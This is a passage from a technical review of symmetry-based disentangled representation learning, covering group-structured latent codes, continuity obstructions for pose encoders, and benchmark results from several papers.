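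Then $G$ is the direct product $G_1 \times G_2$. An equivariant code is disentangled with respect to this split if the latent space divides in the same way, $Z = Z_1 \oplus Z_2$, and each group acts only on its own part:

$$(g_1, g_2)\cdot(z_1, z_2) = (g_1\cdot z_1,\; g_2 \cdot z_2).$$

The maps on the two parts may be nonlinear. Linear symmetry-based disentanglement also requires them to be matrices, so that every latent operator has the form

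$$\rho(g_1, g_2) = \begin{pmatrix} \rho_1(g_1) & 0 \\ 0 & \rho_2(g_2) \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are group representations of $G_1$ and $G_2$. With $K$ groups there are $K$ blocks.

Both approaches require each latent number to concern only one factor or group, but they differ in how many numbers may represent a factor. Most older methods aim for one, while Higgins and colleagues allow a block of any size. They also allow blocks that do not line up with the coordinates of the code, so a change of coordinates may be needed to reveal the blocks.

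### Two positions in four numbers

Consider an object on a grid of $N$ by $N$ positions that re-enters on the opposite side when it leaves the image. Horizontal steps form a copy of the cyclic group $C_N$, and vertical steps form another. An object in column $x$ and row $y$ can have the code

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{N},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{N},\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi y}{N},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi y}{N}\right).$$

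For $N = 10$, each step is a tenth of a full circle, or 36 degrees. The matrices for one step to the right and one step up are

$$\begin{pmatrix} R(36) & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & R(36) \end{pmatrix}.$$

An object at $(0, 0)$ has the code $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. A step to the right changes this to about $(0.81, 0.59, 1, 0)$, and a step up then gives $(0.81, 0.59, 0.81, 0.59)$. Taking the two steps in the reverse order gives the same result, and ten steps in one direction restore the original code. In Higgins and colleagues' version, the object can also step around a circle of hues, which adds a third pair of numbers to the code.

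A linear code cannot record the two positions with only one number for each. In a block of one number, a step must multiply the number by some constant $a$, and $N$ steps must leave it unchanged, so $a^N = 1$. The only real solutions are $a = 1$, where a step has no effect, and $a = -1$, which works for even $N$ but records only whether the position is odd or even. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, make the stronger claim that every linear disentangled code of two numbers is constant. They overlook $a = -1$ in their proof, but they are right that such a code cannot record the positions.

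Higgins and colleagues trained CCI-VAE, an older type of method, on the grid with changing colours. It learned roughly one number for each position coordinate and one for the colour. This code is approximately disentangled in the nonlinear sense, but a step adds to a coordinate's number instead of multiplying a vector by a matrix, and the code does not wrap around at the grid's edge. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave CCI-VAE four numbers for the two position coordinates, it used only two.

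Exact matrices do not guarantee separate blocks either. Suppose we replace $x$ by $x + y$ in the first pair of the code. The code still determines both positions, and its matrices are still exact. A step to the right still rotates only the first pair, but a step up now rotates both, so the code is not disentangled with respect to horizontal and vertical steps. It is disentangled with respect to a different split of the same group, into horizontal steps and diagonal steps that go one place left and one place up, because a diagonal step leaves $x + y$ unchanged and rotates only the second pair.

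A claim of disentanglement must therefore specify how the group is split. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the group alone does not determine which split is natural, and that a group may even split into parts that mix position with colour. They suggest that an agent could find a useful split by acting and observing what stays the same.

Some groups, such as the group of quarter turns, $C_4$, do not split. Higgins and colleagues mistakenly give $C_4$ as an example of a cyclic group that splits further. It would have to split into $C_2 \times C_2$, where doing any operation twice changes nothing, but two quarter turns make a half turn. A cyclic group splits only into parts whose sizes share no common factor, as $C_6$ splits into $C_2 \times C_3$.

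### Rotation in three dimensions

A solid object's rotations about the $x$, $y$ and $z$ axes cannot each have their own block, because operations from different parts of a direct product must give the same result in either order, and these rotations do not. A quarter turn about the $x$ axis takes the point $(x, y, z)$ to $(x, -z, y)$, and a quarter turn about the $y$ axis takes it to $(z, y, -x)$. The point $(0, 0, 1)$ ends at $(0, -1, 0)$ if the turn about $x$ comes first, and at $(1, 0, 0)$ if the turn about $y$ comes first.

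The group of rotations in three dimensions, $SO(3)$, thus needs a block that all three kinds of rotation share. The smallest block that responds to them has three numbers. If the object can also change colour, colour can have its own block, because the whole group is then $SO(3) \times G_c$, where $G_c$ contains the colour changes.

One block of three numbers holds a vector. A rotation about the vector's direction leaves it unchanged, so the block does not record an object's full orientation. With two copies of the block, the code can hold two vectors in different directions, which together determine the orientation.

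### Why still images are not enough

Locatello and colleagues prove that still images alone cannot determine which factors a code should separate. Suppose there are at least two independent factors, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$. Their theorem states that infinitely many invertible maps $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. With two standard Gaussian factors, a rotation by 45 degrees is such a map:

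$$f(z_1, z_2) = \left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2},\; \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

The theorem also covers distributions without this circular symmetry. For example, if two factors are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can stretch each into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching.

The same images could be generated from $z$, or by drawing $\hat z = f(z)$ and generating them from $f^{-1}(\hat z)$. Both processes produce every image equally often, so a method that receives only images will learn the same code in either case. That code cannot be disentangled for both $z$ and $\hat z$. This argument applies to any method and any amount of unlabelled data, whereas the earlier relabelling argument concerned the loss of an autoencoder.

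Locatello and colleagues point out that disentanglement may still be possible despite the theorem, because real data may have further structure and a network may be biased towards the right factors. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) summarise the results in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. A model with a lucky seed and bad settings could easily score higher than one with an unlucky seed and the best settings. Settings that had worked on another dataset did better than random ones only 59.3 per cent of the time, and the training losses were almost uncorrelated with disentanglement. Without labels, there was therefore no reliable way to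 pick out the good models.

For definitions based on groups, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give a more direct argument. An action cycles an object's color through red, green and blue in one world, and through red, blue and green in another. The two worlds can produce identical still images, but the action has different effects in them, so no latent operator can be correct for both. Learning the operator therefore requires transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the resulting image. The argument does not require the learner to choose the actions.

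With three colours equally spaced on a circle, the same code works in both worlds, because only the direction of rotation changes. With four colours, the code may also have to change. If red, yellow, green and blue are at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, then $R(90)$ takes each to the next. For an action that follows the order red, green, yellow, blue, the matrix would have to take $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. No matrix can do this, because any matrix that takes $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$ also takes $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$. The encoder must therefore place the colours in a different order.

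Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, compared learning from still images with learning from transitions. They used pictures of a ball on a 10 by 10 grid whose opposite edges are joined. Pictures of the ball at neighbouring positions overlap, and two kinds of variational autoencoder used this overlap to arrange the codes in a grid, but they did not join its opposite edges. Quessard and colleagues then replaced each picture with a list of zeros and a single 1 that marked the ball's position. This made all positions equally far apart, and neither autoencoder found any structure. The paper's own method, which used transitions, found the grid with its edges joined in both cases.

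A model can learn the matrices from transitions, but it may still need help to separate the blocks. The Forward-VAE of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues learns a 4-by-4 matrix for each action (left, right, up and down). They fixed most entries in advance so that horizontal actions could change only the first pair of latent numbers and vertical actions only the second. After training on 15,000 transitions, the learned matrices were rotations by about 60 degrees, with a mean squared difference from the ideal matrices of around $10^{-4}$.

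When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues let the model learn all 16 matrix entries, the matrices still described the actions, but the researchers judged that the code was no longer disentangled. Their criterion was that changing one latent number should move the object along only one axis. This is stricter than the definition of Higgins and colleagues, which allows blocks in any coordinates, so the learned code might still have satisfied that definition.

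### Matrices built from plane rotations

Quessard and colleagues do not assign the blocks in advance. For a code of $n$ numbers, let $R_{i,j}(\theta)$ be the matrix that rotates coordinates $i$ and $j$ by the angle $\theta$ and leaves the others alone. The operator for an action is a product of one such rotation for every pair of coordinates:

$$\rho = \prod_{i<j} R_{i,j}(\theta_{i,j}).$$

Four latent numbers form six pairs, so the model learns six rotation angles for each action. The product of these rotations preserves lengths, and the encoder gives every code length 1. During training, the model encodes one image, applies the matrices for the next few actions and compares the decoded results with the true images.

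A penalty favours actions that use only one plane. For each action $a$, it leaves out the largest angle and adds up the squares of the rest:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \sum_a \Big(\sum_{i<j} |\theta^a_{i,j}|^2 - \max_{i<j} |\theta^a_{i,j}|^2\Big).$$

An action that rotates only one plane, by 0.6 radians, adds nothing to this sum. If it also rotates a second plane by 0.2 radians, it adds 0.04.

On the 10-by-10 grid, training with the penalty gave $L_{\text{ent}} = 1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. Steps up and down rotated coordinates 1 and 4 by 36 degrees in opposite directions, and steps left and right did the same to coordinates 2 and 3. Without the penalty, the model also learned the wrapped grid, but its actions mixed the coordinates and $L_{\text{ent}}$ was 0.32.

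Exact matching requires horizontal and vertical actions to use different planes, although the penalty does not explicitly require this. If the two planes shared a single coordinate, the order of the actions would matter. If both actions rotated the same plane by multiples of 36 degrees, there would be at most ten codes for 100 positions.

The resulting split depends on the available actions. If these were "right" and "up and to the right", the penalty would favour one plane for each, and a step straight up would rotate both planes. This is the same kind of mixing as in the $x + y$ example.

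In a harder test, the model received pictures of a teapot against a coloured background. Six actions turned the teapot by 72 degrees in either direction about one of three axes, and two moved forwards or backwards through five background colours. The model had five latent numbers and no information about which actions belonged together. It learned to represent the six turns as 72-degree rotations of three of the numbers, and the colour changes as 72-degree rotations of the other two. Because a single three-number block cannot represent a full orientation, this result is better evidence that the model learned the right matrices than that its latent code keeps all the information about the teapot.

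Separate blocks also helped with prediction. On a 5-by-5 grid, Quessard and colleagues compared their method with a network that encoded and decoded the image again at every step. The network's error grew quickly with the number of steps. Across 20 random seeds, their model with matrices had lower errors, and adding the penalty reduced them further.

*Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) describes a related penalty that does not require matrices. A set $\sigma(a)$ lists the latent coordinates that action $a$ should leave unchanged, and the loss includes the size of any predicted change in them. The remaining coordinates can change nonlinearly. However, the method must be given the sets $\sigma(a)$, whereas a model trained with the penalty of Quessard and colleagues learns which coordinates to use.

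### A score for separate blocks

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, developed a score called $D_{\text{LSBD}}$. Suppose that each image in a dataset is a transformed version of one base image, $x_n = g_nx_0$, and that the operations $g_n$ are known. If the encoder is exactly equivariant with operators $\rho$, then undoing each operation in latent space always leads back to the same code:

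$$\rho(g_n)^{-1}E(x_n) = E(x_0).$$

For an imperfect encoder, the results are scattered. Let $v_n = \rho(g_n)^{-1}E(x_n)$, and let $\bar v$ be the mean of these vectors. Their spread is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \lVert v_n - \bar v\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{n=1}^N\sum_{m=1}^N \lVert v_n - v_m\rVert^2.$$

If the operators preserve lengths, we can multiply both vectors in the last term by $\rho(g_n)$ without changing the distance between them:

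$$\lVert v_n - v_m\rVert = \lVert E(x_n) - \rho(g_ng_m^{-1})E(x_m)\rVert.$$

The operation $g_ng_m^{-1}$ turns $x_m$ into $x_n$, so the right side is the equivariance error for that pair of images. The spread is therefore half the average squared equivariance error over all pairs. $D_{\text{LSBD}}$ is the smallest spread over all sets of operators with the required blocks. The definition scales each block so that its codes have an average squared length of 1, so that shrinking the codes can't improve the score.

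Searching through all possible operators is impractical, so Tonnaer and colleagues compute an upper bound for groups of plane rotations:

1. For each group, subtract from every code the average over that group's operations, with the other groups' operations held fixed. In a disentangled code, this leaves only the part that the group changes.
2. Keep the two directions in which the remaining vectors vary most.
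3. For each whole number $\omega$ from $-10$ to $10$, undo an operation with angle $\theta$ by applying $R(-\omega\theta)$. Compute the spread and keep the smallest.
4. Average the results over the groups.

A small case shows how the score treats the one-number codes that older methods learn. Take an object with four horizontal positions on a wrapped image, so that each step corresponds to 90 degrees. If the codes are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, undoing the steps with $\omega = 1$ gives $(1,0)$ every time, and the spread is 0. Now suppose that the code simply records position along a line, as $-1.5$, $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $1.5$. With a second coordinate of zero, undoing the steps gives

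$$(-1.5,\, 0), \quad (0,\, 0.5), \quad (-0.5,\, 0), \quad (0,\, 1.5).$$

The mean is $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and the average squared distance from it is 0.75. The original codes have an average squared length of 1.25, so the scaled score is $0.75/1.25 = 0.6$. No other value of $\omega$ gives a better score. With 64 positions, the score of such a code rises to about 0.70.

In an earlier version of this work, *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, Pérez Rey, Tonnaer and colleagues (2020) checked the score on ideal codes for two angles. The score was practically zero and stayed so after they mixed the coordinates with a random matrix, as it should, because the definition does not depend on coordinates.

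A score of zero does not show that the code is informative, because the constant and second-harmonic codes described earlier also score zero. One also has to check reconstruction.

### How many labels the models needed

Tonnaer and colleagues also used the spread as a training loss. Their model, LSBD-VAE, has fixed rotation matrices and a latent space made of one circle for each group. They train it partly on ordinary images and partly on images related by known operations.

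Three of their datasets have two groups and 4,096 images each. They show a white square that moves in two directions, an arrow that turns and changes colour, and an airplane that does the same. Two other datasets show 626 airplane models and 100 everyday objects, each from many angles. For these, the model represents the angle as a point on a circle and the object's identity as five real numbers. The table gives scores averaged over ten runs, and lower is better. "Older methods" are the standard variational autoencoder and five variants that use no labels.

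| Model | Square | Arrow | Airplane | 626 airplanes | 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the older methods | 0.634 | 1.013 | 1.289 | 0.281 | 0.406 |
| Quessard and colleagues | 1.686 | 1.183 | 0.558 | 0.134 | 0.396 |
| LSBD-VAE, no labels | 0.749 | 1.627 | 1.165 | 0.731 | 0.515 |
| LSBD-VAE, 256 labelled pairs | 0.104 | 1.475 | 0.153 | – | – |
| LSBD-VAE, 768 labelled pairs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.180 | – | – |
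| LSBD-VAE, all images labelled | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Under the scaling in the definition, neither a single block's score nor an average over blocks can exceed 1. Some of the published scores are above 1, so they must be on a different scale or be sums over blocks. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the absolute values.

Without labels, LSBD-VAE did badly on all five datasets even though its latent space already consisted of the right number of circles. This supports the argument that still images are not enough. Scores became consistently good with a moderate number of labelled pairs (256 for the airplane, 512 for the square and 768 for the arrow), which involve between an eighth and three eighths of the images. Fifty recorded paths of 100 steps each also worked, with scores of 0.005, 0.016 and 0.185 on the first three datasets.

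LSBD-VAE had an advantage because it was trained on nearly the same quantity that the score measures. But with 768 labelled pairs, most of the images had no label, and the score for the square and the arrow was still zero over the whole dataset. The labels must therefore have also helped to organise the codes of the unlabelled images. The model must be given the group and its split in advance. The method of Quessard and colleagues does not need this information, but Tonnaer and colleagues only partly reproduced its results. On the arrow dataset, for example, it learned the rotation but not the colour.

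A model can score well on older measures of disentanglement and poorly on $D_{\text{LSBD}}$, or the reverse. On the airplane dataset, the standard variational autoencoder scored 1.000 and 0.947 out of 1 on two common older measures, but its $D_{\text{LSBD}}$ was 1.342. On the square dataset, an LSBD-VAE trained on fully labelled data had a perfect $D_{\text{LSBD}}$ but scored below 0.03 on two measures that reward encoding each factor in a single number. Tonnaer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the square's position coordinates, which wrap around and so need two numbers each.

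### Learning which coordinates vary

In the model of Jin and colleagues described earlier, a person decides in advance which latent numbers rotate with the object and which stay fixed. Swarnali, Zhang and Hossain (2025), in *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations*, let training decide. Each latent coordinate $j$ has a learned number $\alpha_j$ and a mask value

$$M_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1/(1 + e^{-\alpha_j}) > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

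Coordinates with $M_j = 1$ form the varying part $z_v$, and the others form the fixed part $z_i$. The threshold $\tau$ worked best between 0.5 and 0.6. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores the jump when computing the gradient for $\alpha_j$.

The training data are pairs of images with a known rotation $g$ between them. The loss has three terms:

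$$\lVert D(gz_v, z_i) - gx\rVert^2 + \lVert z_i - z_i'\rVert^2 + \lVert gz_v - z_v'\rVert^2,$$

where $z_v'$ and $z_i'$ are the two parts of the code of the rotated image. The terms require the decoded image to be correct, the fixed part to stay fixed and the varying part to change as predicted. The last two mattered for three-dimensional brain scans, where removing either one lowered the quality of the predicted images from 31.6 decibels to less than 28. For digits with a white block, removing either made almost no difference.

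Swarnali and colleagues report 30.6 decibels for rotated digits and 27.2 for digits with a block. When they ran Jin and colleagues' model, they got 18.6 in both cases. But Jin and colleagues had reported 26.1 and 23.6 on similar tests, so the learned mask probably helps less than this comparison suggests.

The mask did not separate a digit's identity from its orientation. Rotation does not change which digit an image shows, yet a classifier recognised 93 per cent of rotated digits from the varying part and only 20 per cent from the fixed part. Swarnali and colleagues interpret this as a successful separation, and it does fit a split between what moves and what stays still, since the whole digit moves. For digits with a block, the classifier reached 44 per cent accuracy from the fixed part, so that part contained more than the block.

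A single mask also cannot give two groups separate blocks, because it only divides the code into coordinates that vary and those that do not. If a digit could both rotate and change colour, both operations would act on the same block of varying coordinates unless the model divided that block further.

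## Why separate blocks can make an encoder discontinuous

Neural networks normally compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the code. Some ways of dividing a latent code into blocks would require the code to jump, which a continuous network can only approximate.

### A full turn in one number

Suppose one latent number records an object's angle, from 0 to 360 degrees. The number is close to 360 just before the object completes a turn and close to 0 just after, although the two images are almost identical. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) use this example in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* and point out that the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ has no such jump.

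Smoothing out the jump doesn't help, because every continuous one-number code is wrong by 180 degrees for some angle, as Xiang and Li (2020) prove in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*. Let $p(\theta)$ be the recorded number. After a full turn, $p$ must return to its starting value, so the error $\theta - p(\theta)$ ends 360 degrees higher than it began. The error changes continuously, so it passes through every value in between, including an odd multiple of 180 degrees.

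Zhou and colleagues show that the smallest continuous code for rotations in three dimensions has five numbers. They also give a continuous six-number code, which consists of two columns of the rotation matrix. When they trained networks to encode and recover rotations, discontinuous codes had mean errors up to 14 times higher than continuous ones, with errors above 170 degrees for some rotations.

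Two numbers can encode a plane angle continuously, but training may not produce such a code. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), the encoder outputs two numbers and then scales the pair to length 1. For a rotating L-shaped piece, which has no symmetry, two of the three training runs shown ended with the unscaled outputs in a figure eight. The outputs crossed near the origin, where a small movement changes the scaled code abruptly. Training can also get stuck with the wrong winding number, which counts how often a closed loop of codes circles the origin. A good code for one full turn needs a winding number of 1 or $-1$. Gradual training can correct a wrong value only if the loop passes through the origin.

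### The argument against a separate pose block

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, ask whether a code can keep an object's pose apart from its shape. They divide the encoder into a pose code $f_E$ and a shape code $f_I$, and consider a finite group $G$, such as the rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. Their proof that no such encoder exists has four premises:

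- The pose code is equivariant and the shape code is invariant.
- The pose code contains no information about shape. For any two images, some operation in $G$ takes the pose code of one to the pose code of the other.
- The two codes together determine the image.
- The encoder and decoder are continuous, and the encoder accepts every possible image.

The $|G|$ rotated versions of an image without any symmetry share a shape code, so they must have $|G|$ different pose codes. By the second premise, every other image has one of these same pose codes. One can fade the image gradually into a rotated version of itself, and every stage of the fade is also an image. The pose code must therefore jump from one of the $|G|$ isolated values to another at some point during the fade.

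Symmetric shapes show where such jumps occur. Let $s$ be a centred equilateral triangle and $g$ a rotation by 120 degrees, so that $gs = s$. Equivariance then gives

$$f_E(s) = f_E(gs) = \rho(g)f_E(s).$$

If the latent operator $\rho(g)$ is $R(120)$, the only solution is $f_E(s) = 0$. But the second premise requires the triangle to share a pose code with asymmetric shapes, whose codes lie on a circle of some radius, say 1. Since 0 is not on that circle, no code for the triangle meets both requirements, even if the encoder can be discontinuous.

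Denting one corner of the triangle to a depth $\varepsilon$ gives a new image $x$. The rotated version $gx$ has its dent in a different corner. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, both images approach the same triangle, but their pose codes stay 120 degrees apart on the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$. The pose code therefore has no limit at the triangle. The same happens near every image that some operation in the group leaves unchanged, including a blank one.

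Bouchacourt and colleagues also argue that the shape code cannot be differentiable at symmetric images, but this part of the proof fails. If images have two pixels, $(a, b)$, and the operation swaps them, the shape code $(a+b,\; ab)$ is differentiable everywhere, is unchanged by the swap, and differs between any two images that are not swaps of each other. The proof shows only that some different shapes, such as a triangle with one dent and a triangle with two dents of half the depth, have the same code to first order in $\varepsilon$. Their codes can still differ by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which a decoder would have to magnify.

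### Letting the pose code shrink to zero

The impossibility disappears if the length of the pose code may depend on the shape. For example, multiplying each pixel's brightness by its position relative to the image centre and summing the results gives a vector that rotates with the image and changes continuously with the pixel values. This vector is zero for the triangle, and its length is proportional to $\varepsilon$ for the dented triangle. A separate rotation block can thus be equivariant and continuous for all images, apart from small errors caused by the pixel grid.

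The drawback is that the pose becomes hard to read near symmetric shapes, where the vector is short. An error of 0.01 changes the direction of a vector of length 1 by at most 0.6 degrees, but it can change the direction of a vector of length 0.02 by 30 degrees. The block also contains some information about shape, since the vector's length depends on how lopsided the object is.

The vector is zero at the triangle, although the triangle does have an orientation, since turning it by 60 degrees changes how it looks. A further block, $(\cos 3\theta, \sin 3\theta)$, can record this orientation because a turn by 120 degrees leaves the block unchanged. *Handling Object Symmetries in CNN-based Pose Estimation* (2020) recommends pose codes that repeat with the object's symmetry for this reason. If a network must output a single rotation, even a dataset of one symmetric object causes a jump. Turning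 the triangle by 120 degrees restores the original image, but an output that follows the turn continuously has also rotated by 120 degrees, so it must jump to return to its original value. Xiang and Li prove the corresponding result in three dimensions, where the five- and six-number codes also fail.

A network can also output a set of possible poses. In *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers*, Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on images with one to five arrows arranged evenly around a centre. They measured how often the predicted code of a rotated image was closer to that image's actual code than to others in a batch of 20. The rate was 37 per cent for a model that output one pose and 88 per cent for a model that output five. For a rotating tetrahedron, cube and icosahedron, which have up to 60 symmetries, the rate rose from 12 per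 cent with one pose to 80 per cent with 80 poses.

The definition of disentanglement by Higgins and colleagues requires separate blocks only when the operations form independent groups, so the argument of Bouchacourt and colleagues does not refute it. Suppose that an operation $h$ changes an object's shape and belongs to a group independent of the rotations, so that $gh = hg$ for every rotation $g$. If $hx$ is symmetric under $g$, then $hgx = ghx = hx$, and undoing $h$ gives $gx = x$, so the original shape had the same symmetry. Changing an irregular shape into an equilateral triangle is therefore not independent of rotation, and the definition does not require a separate block for it.

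### Data without symmetric shapes

Some methods, such as the one in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (2022), assume that symmetric shapes do not occur. This excludes the images for which no pose code of fixed length exists, but nearly symmetric shapes remain difficult. If a dented triangle and its rotated version are a distance $\delta$ apart, their pose codes must still be 1.73 apart, so the encoder has to magnify the difference by a factor of $1.73/\delta$. A continuous function can do this for any finite set of training images, but it may be too steep to learn easily or to work well on new images.

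A jump can be unavoidable even when no input is symmetric. Let each input be a pair of labelled points in the plane, not both at the centre, and let rotations turn both points about the centre. No such pair is symmetric. Suppose a continuous encoder gives each pair a pose code on the unit circle. Put the first point at distance $\cos b$ from the centre in the direction $a$, and the second at distance $\sin b$ in a fixed direction.

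When $b = 0$, the second point is at the centre, so turning $a$ through a full circle rotates the whole input and the pose code circles the origin once. When $b$ is 90 degrees, the first point is at the centre, so $a$ has no effect and the code's winding number around the origin is 0. Because the two points are never both at the centre, a gradual change in $b$ cannot change the winding number. The supposed encoder therefore cannot exist.

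Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove a stronger result in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. They study methods that rotate an input into one or more standard poses and average a network's outputs. For two or more points in the plane, no bounded number of equally weighted poses keeps the average continuous for every network. Unequal weights can keep it continuous. For example, the direction of each point can serve as a candidate pose whose weight falls to zero as the point approaches the centre.

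If the first point never comes near the centre, its direction alone is a continuous pose code. Whether discontinuity arises therefore depends on which shapes the data contain and how one can change gradually into another. A single asymmetric object, like the rabbit of Keurti and colleagues, doesn't cause this problem.

### A shift across the whole latent code

Bouchacourt and colleagues propose latent operators that may act on the entire code, which they call distributed operators. For a cyclic group of $K$ operations, they divide the code into groups of $K$ numbers. Let $M$ be the matrix for one step in the regular representation, which moves each of $K$ numbers one place along. The operator for $k$ steps is

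$$\psi_k = \begin{pmatrix} M^k & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & M^k \end{pmatrix}.$$

For rotations by 120 degrees, a symmetric triangle can have the code $(c, c, c)$, which a shift leaves unchanged. A dented triangle can have the code $(c-\varepsilon, c, c)$, and its rotated version can have $(c, c-\varepsilon, c)$. Similar images then have similar codes, so the encoder can be continuous.

A linear encoder is enough if the operation permutes the pixels in cycles of length $K$, as a sideways shift with wrapped edges does. If the encoder reorders the pixels so that each cycle forms one group of numbers, the operation becomes exactly $\psi_k$. The required encoder therefore exists in this case, but it does not compress the image. The code in the main experiments was also no smaller than the image, with 800 numbers for 784 pixels. Rotations by 36 degrees fit this construction only approximately because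 of the pixel grid.

Whether an operator acts on the whole code depends partly on the coordinates. In suitable coordinates, a shift of ten numbers splits into the blocks $1$, $-1$, $R(36)$, $R(72)$, $R(108)$ and $R(144)$. A code of 800 numbers then has 80 that no rotation changes and 720 that carry pose and shape together. This design therefore has blocks too, and the important difference from the earlier design is that the varying blocks may contain information about shape.

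Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore redefine disentanglement. Their definition requires an equivariant encoder and a separate operator for each factor, but the factors need not occupy separate parts of the code. It allows operations that do not commute, such as rotations and translations. However, an encoder that only copies the pixels also satisfies the definition, so meeting it does not show that a network has separated anything.

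### Experiments with one block and with shifts

Bouchacourt and colleagues first trained variational autoencoders on handwritten digits in ten orientations. When the data contained only 4s, changing a single latent number roughly rotated the decoded digit. Rotation affected many latent numbers when the data contained all ten digits, and a change of coordinates did not confine the effect to a few.

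Bouchacourt and colleagues then gave an autoencoder the true rotation between two images, along with a fixed operator that rotated two latent numbers and left the rest unchanged. The autoencoder rotated some digits correctly and failed on others. On 2,000 shapes, each made by joining five random points with straight lines, it often replaced the shape with a different, stereotyped one. These results are consistent with the theorem but do not confirm it. Few random shapes are symmetric, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger model with more training might succeed.

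They also compared the two operators in linear autoencoders. The table shows the mean squared error on test images. For the last column, the model had to infer the step between the two images by comparing their codes.

| Images and operation | One rotation block | Shift, step given | Shift, step inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, rotated | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Shapes, moved sideways | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
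| Digits, rotated | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Digits, moved sideways | 0.0838 | 0.0079 | – |

Every linear encoder is continuous, so discontinuity explains little of the large differences. An invariant linear code gives an image and its rotated versions the same value, so it can depend only on their average, which is a blur. A network with a single rotation block has only two more numbers to describe everything the blur leaves out. A fairer test of the theorem would compare the operators in nonlinear networks of equal size.

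To handle combined operations, Bouchacourt and colleagues placed a learned linear layer between one shift operator and the next. With four rotations and five translations in each direction, the error was 0.0049 for shapes and 0.0040 for digits. The training data included all combinations of the operations, so these low errors do not show that the model can handle new combinations.

### Unseen angles and combinations

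*Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026) tested whether latent operators extend beyond the operations in the training data. Dinh and Deny put blue handwritten digits on random black-and-white checkerboards and either rotated the digits in steps of 36 degrees or moved them in steps of two pixels, wrapping around at the edges. There were therefore 10 rotations and 14 positions in each direction. They left out the 9s, which look like upside-down 6s. Training included only rotations of up to 72 degrees and shifts of up to four pixels either way.

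The model has a linear encoder $E$ with 70 latent numbers, and a small classifier takes the place of a decoder. Training uses two versions of a digit, $x_1$ and $x_2$, at known steps $k_1$ and $k_2$. The model undoes both steps in latent space with a matrix $\varphi$, classifies the first result and penalises any difference between the two:

$$\lVert \varphi^{-k_1}E(x_1) - \varphi^{-k_2}E(x_2)\rVert^2.$$

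In one version, $\varphi$ is a fixed shift matrix. In the other, the model learns every entry of $\varphi$, starting from a random orthogonal matrix, with a periodicity penalty $\lVert\varphi^{70} - I\rVert$.

Dinh and Deny set the exponent to the length of the code, 70, and say that it did not have to be tailored to the true period. But 70 is a multiple of both 10 and 14, so a correct operator for either kind of movement satisfies the penalty exactly. With an exponent of 64, a correct rotation operator would violate it, because $\varphi^{64}$ would equal $\varphi^4$. Their experiments do not show how well the method works when the exponent is not a multiple of the true period.

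At test time the model is not given how far the digit has moved. It tries undoing every possible step, compares the results with the codes of 2,000 reference images in known positions, and uses the step that gives the closest match. The table shows the lowest accuracy, in per cent, among the movements that occurred in training ("seen") and among those that did not ("unseen").

| Model | Rotation, seen | Rotation, unseen | Vertical, seen | Vertical, unseen | Horizontal, seen | Horizontal, unseen |
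|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 74.5 | 25.2 | 78.5 | 13.6 | 87.5 | 28.3 |
| Fixed shift | 86.7 | 85.8 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 89.6 |
| Learned matrix | 85.4 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

Both operators worked almost as well for unseen rotations and vertical shifts as for seen ones. The learned matrix did worse on large horizontal shifts, although Dinh and Deny write that accuracy for translations stayed above 90 per cent even far outside the training range. Most rotation errors came from choosing the wrong step. When the model received the true angle, it was at least 95 per cent accurate at every angle with either operator.

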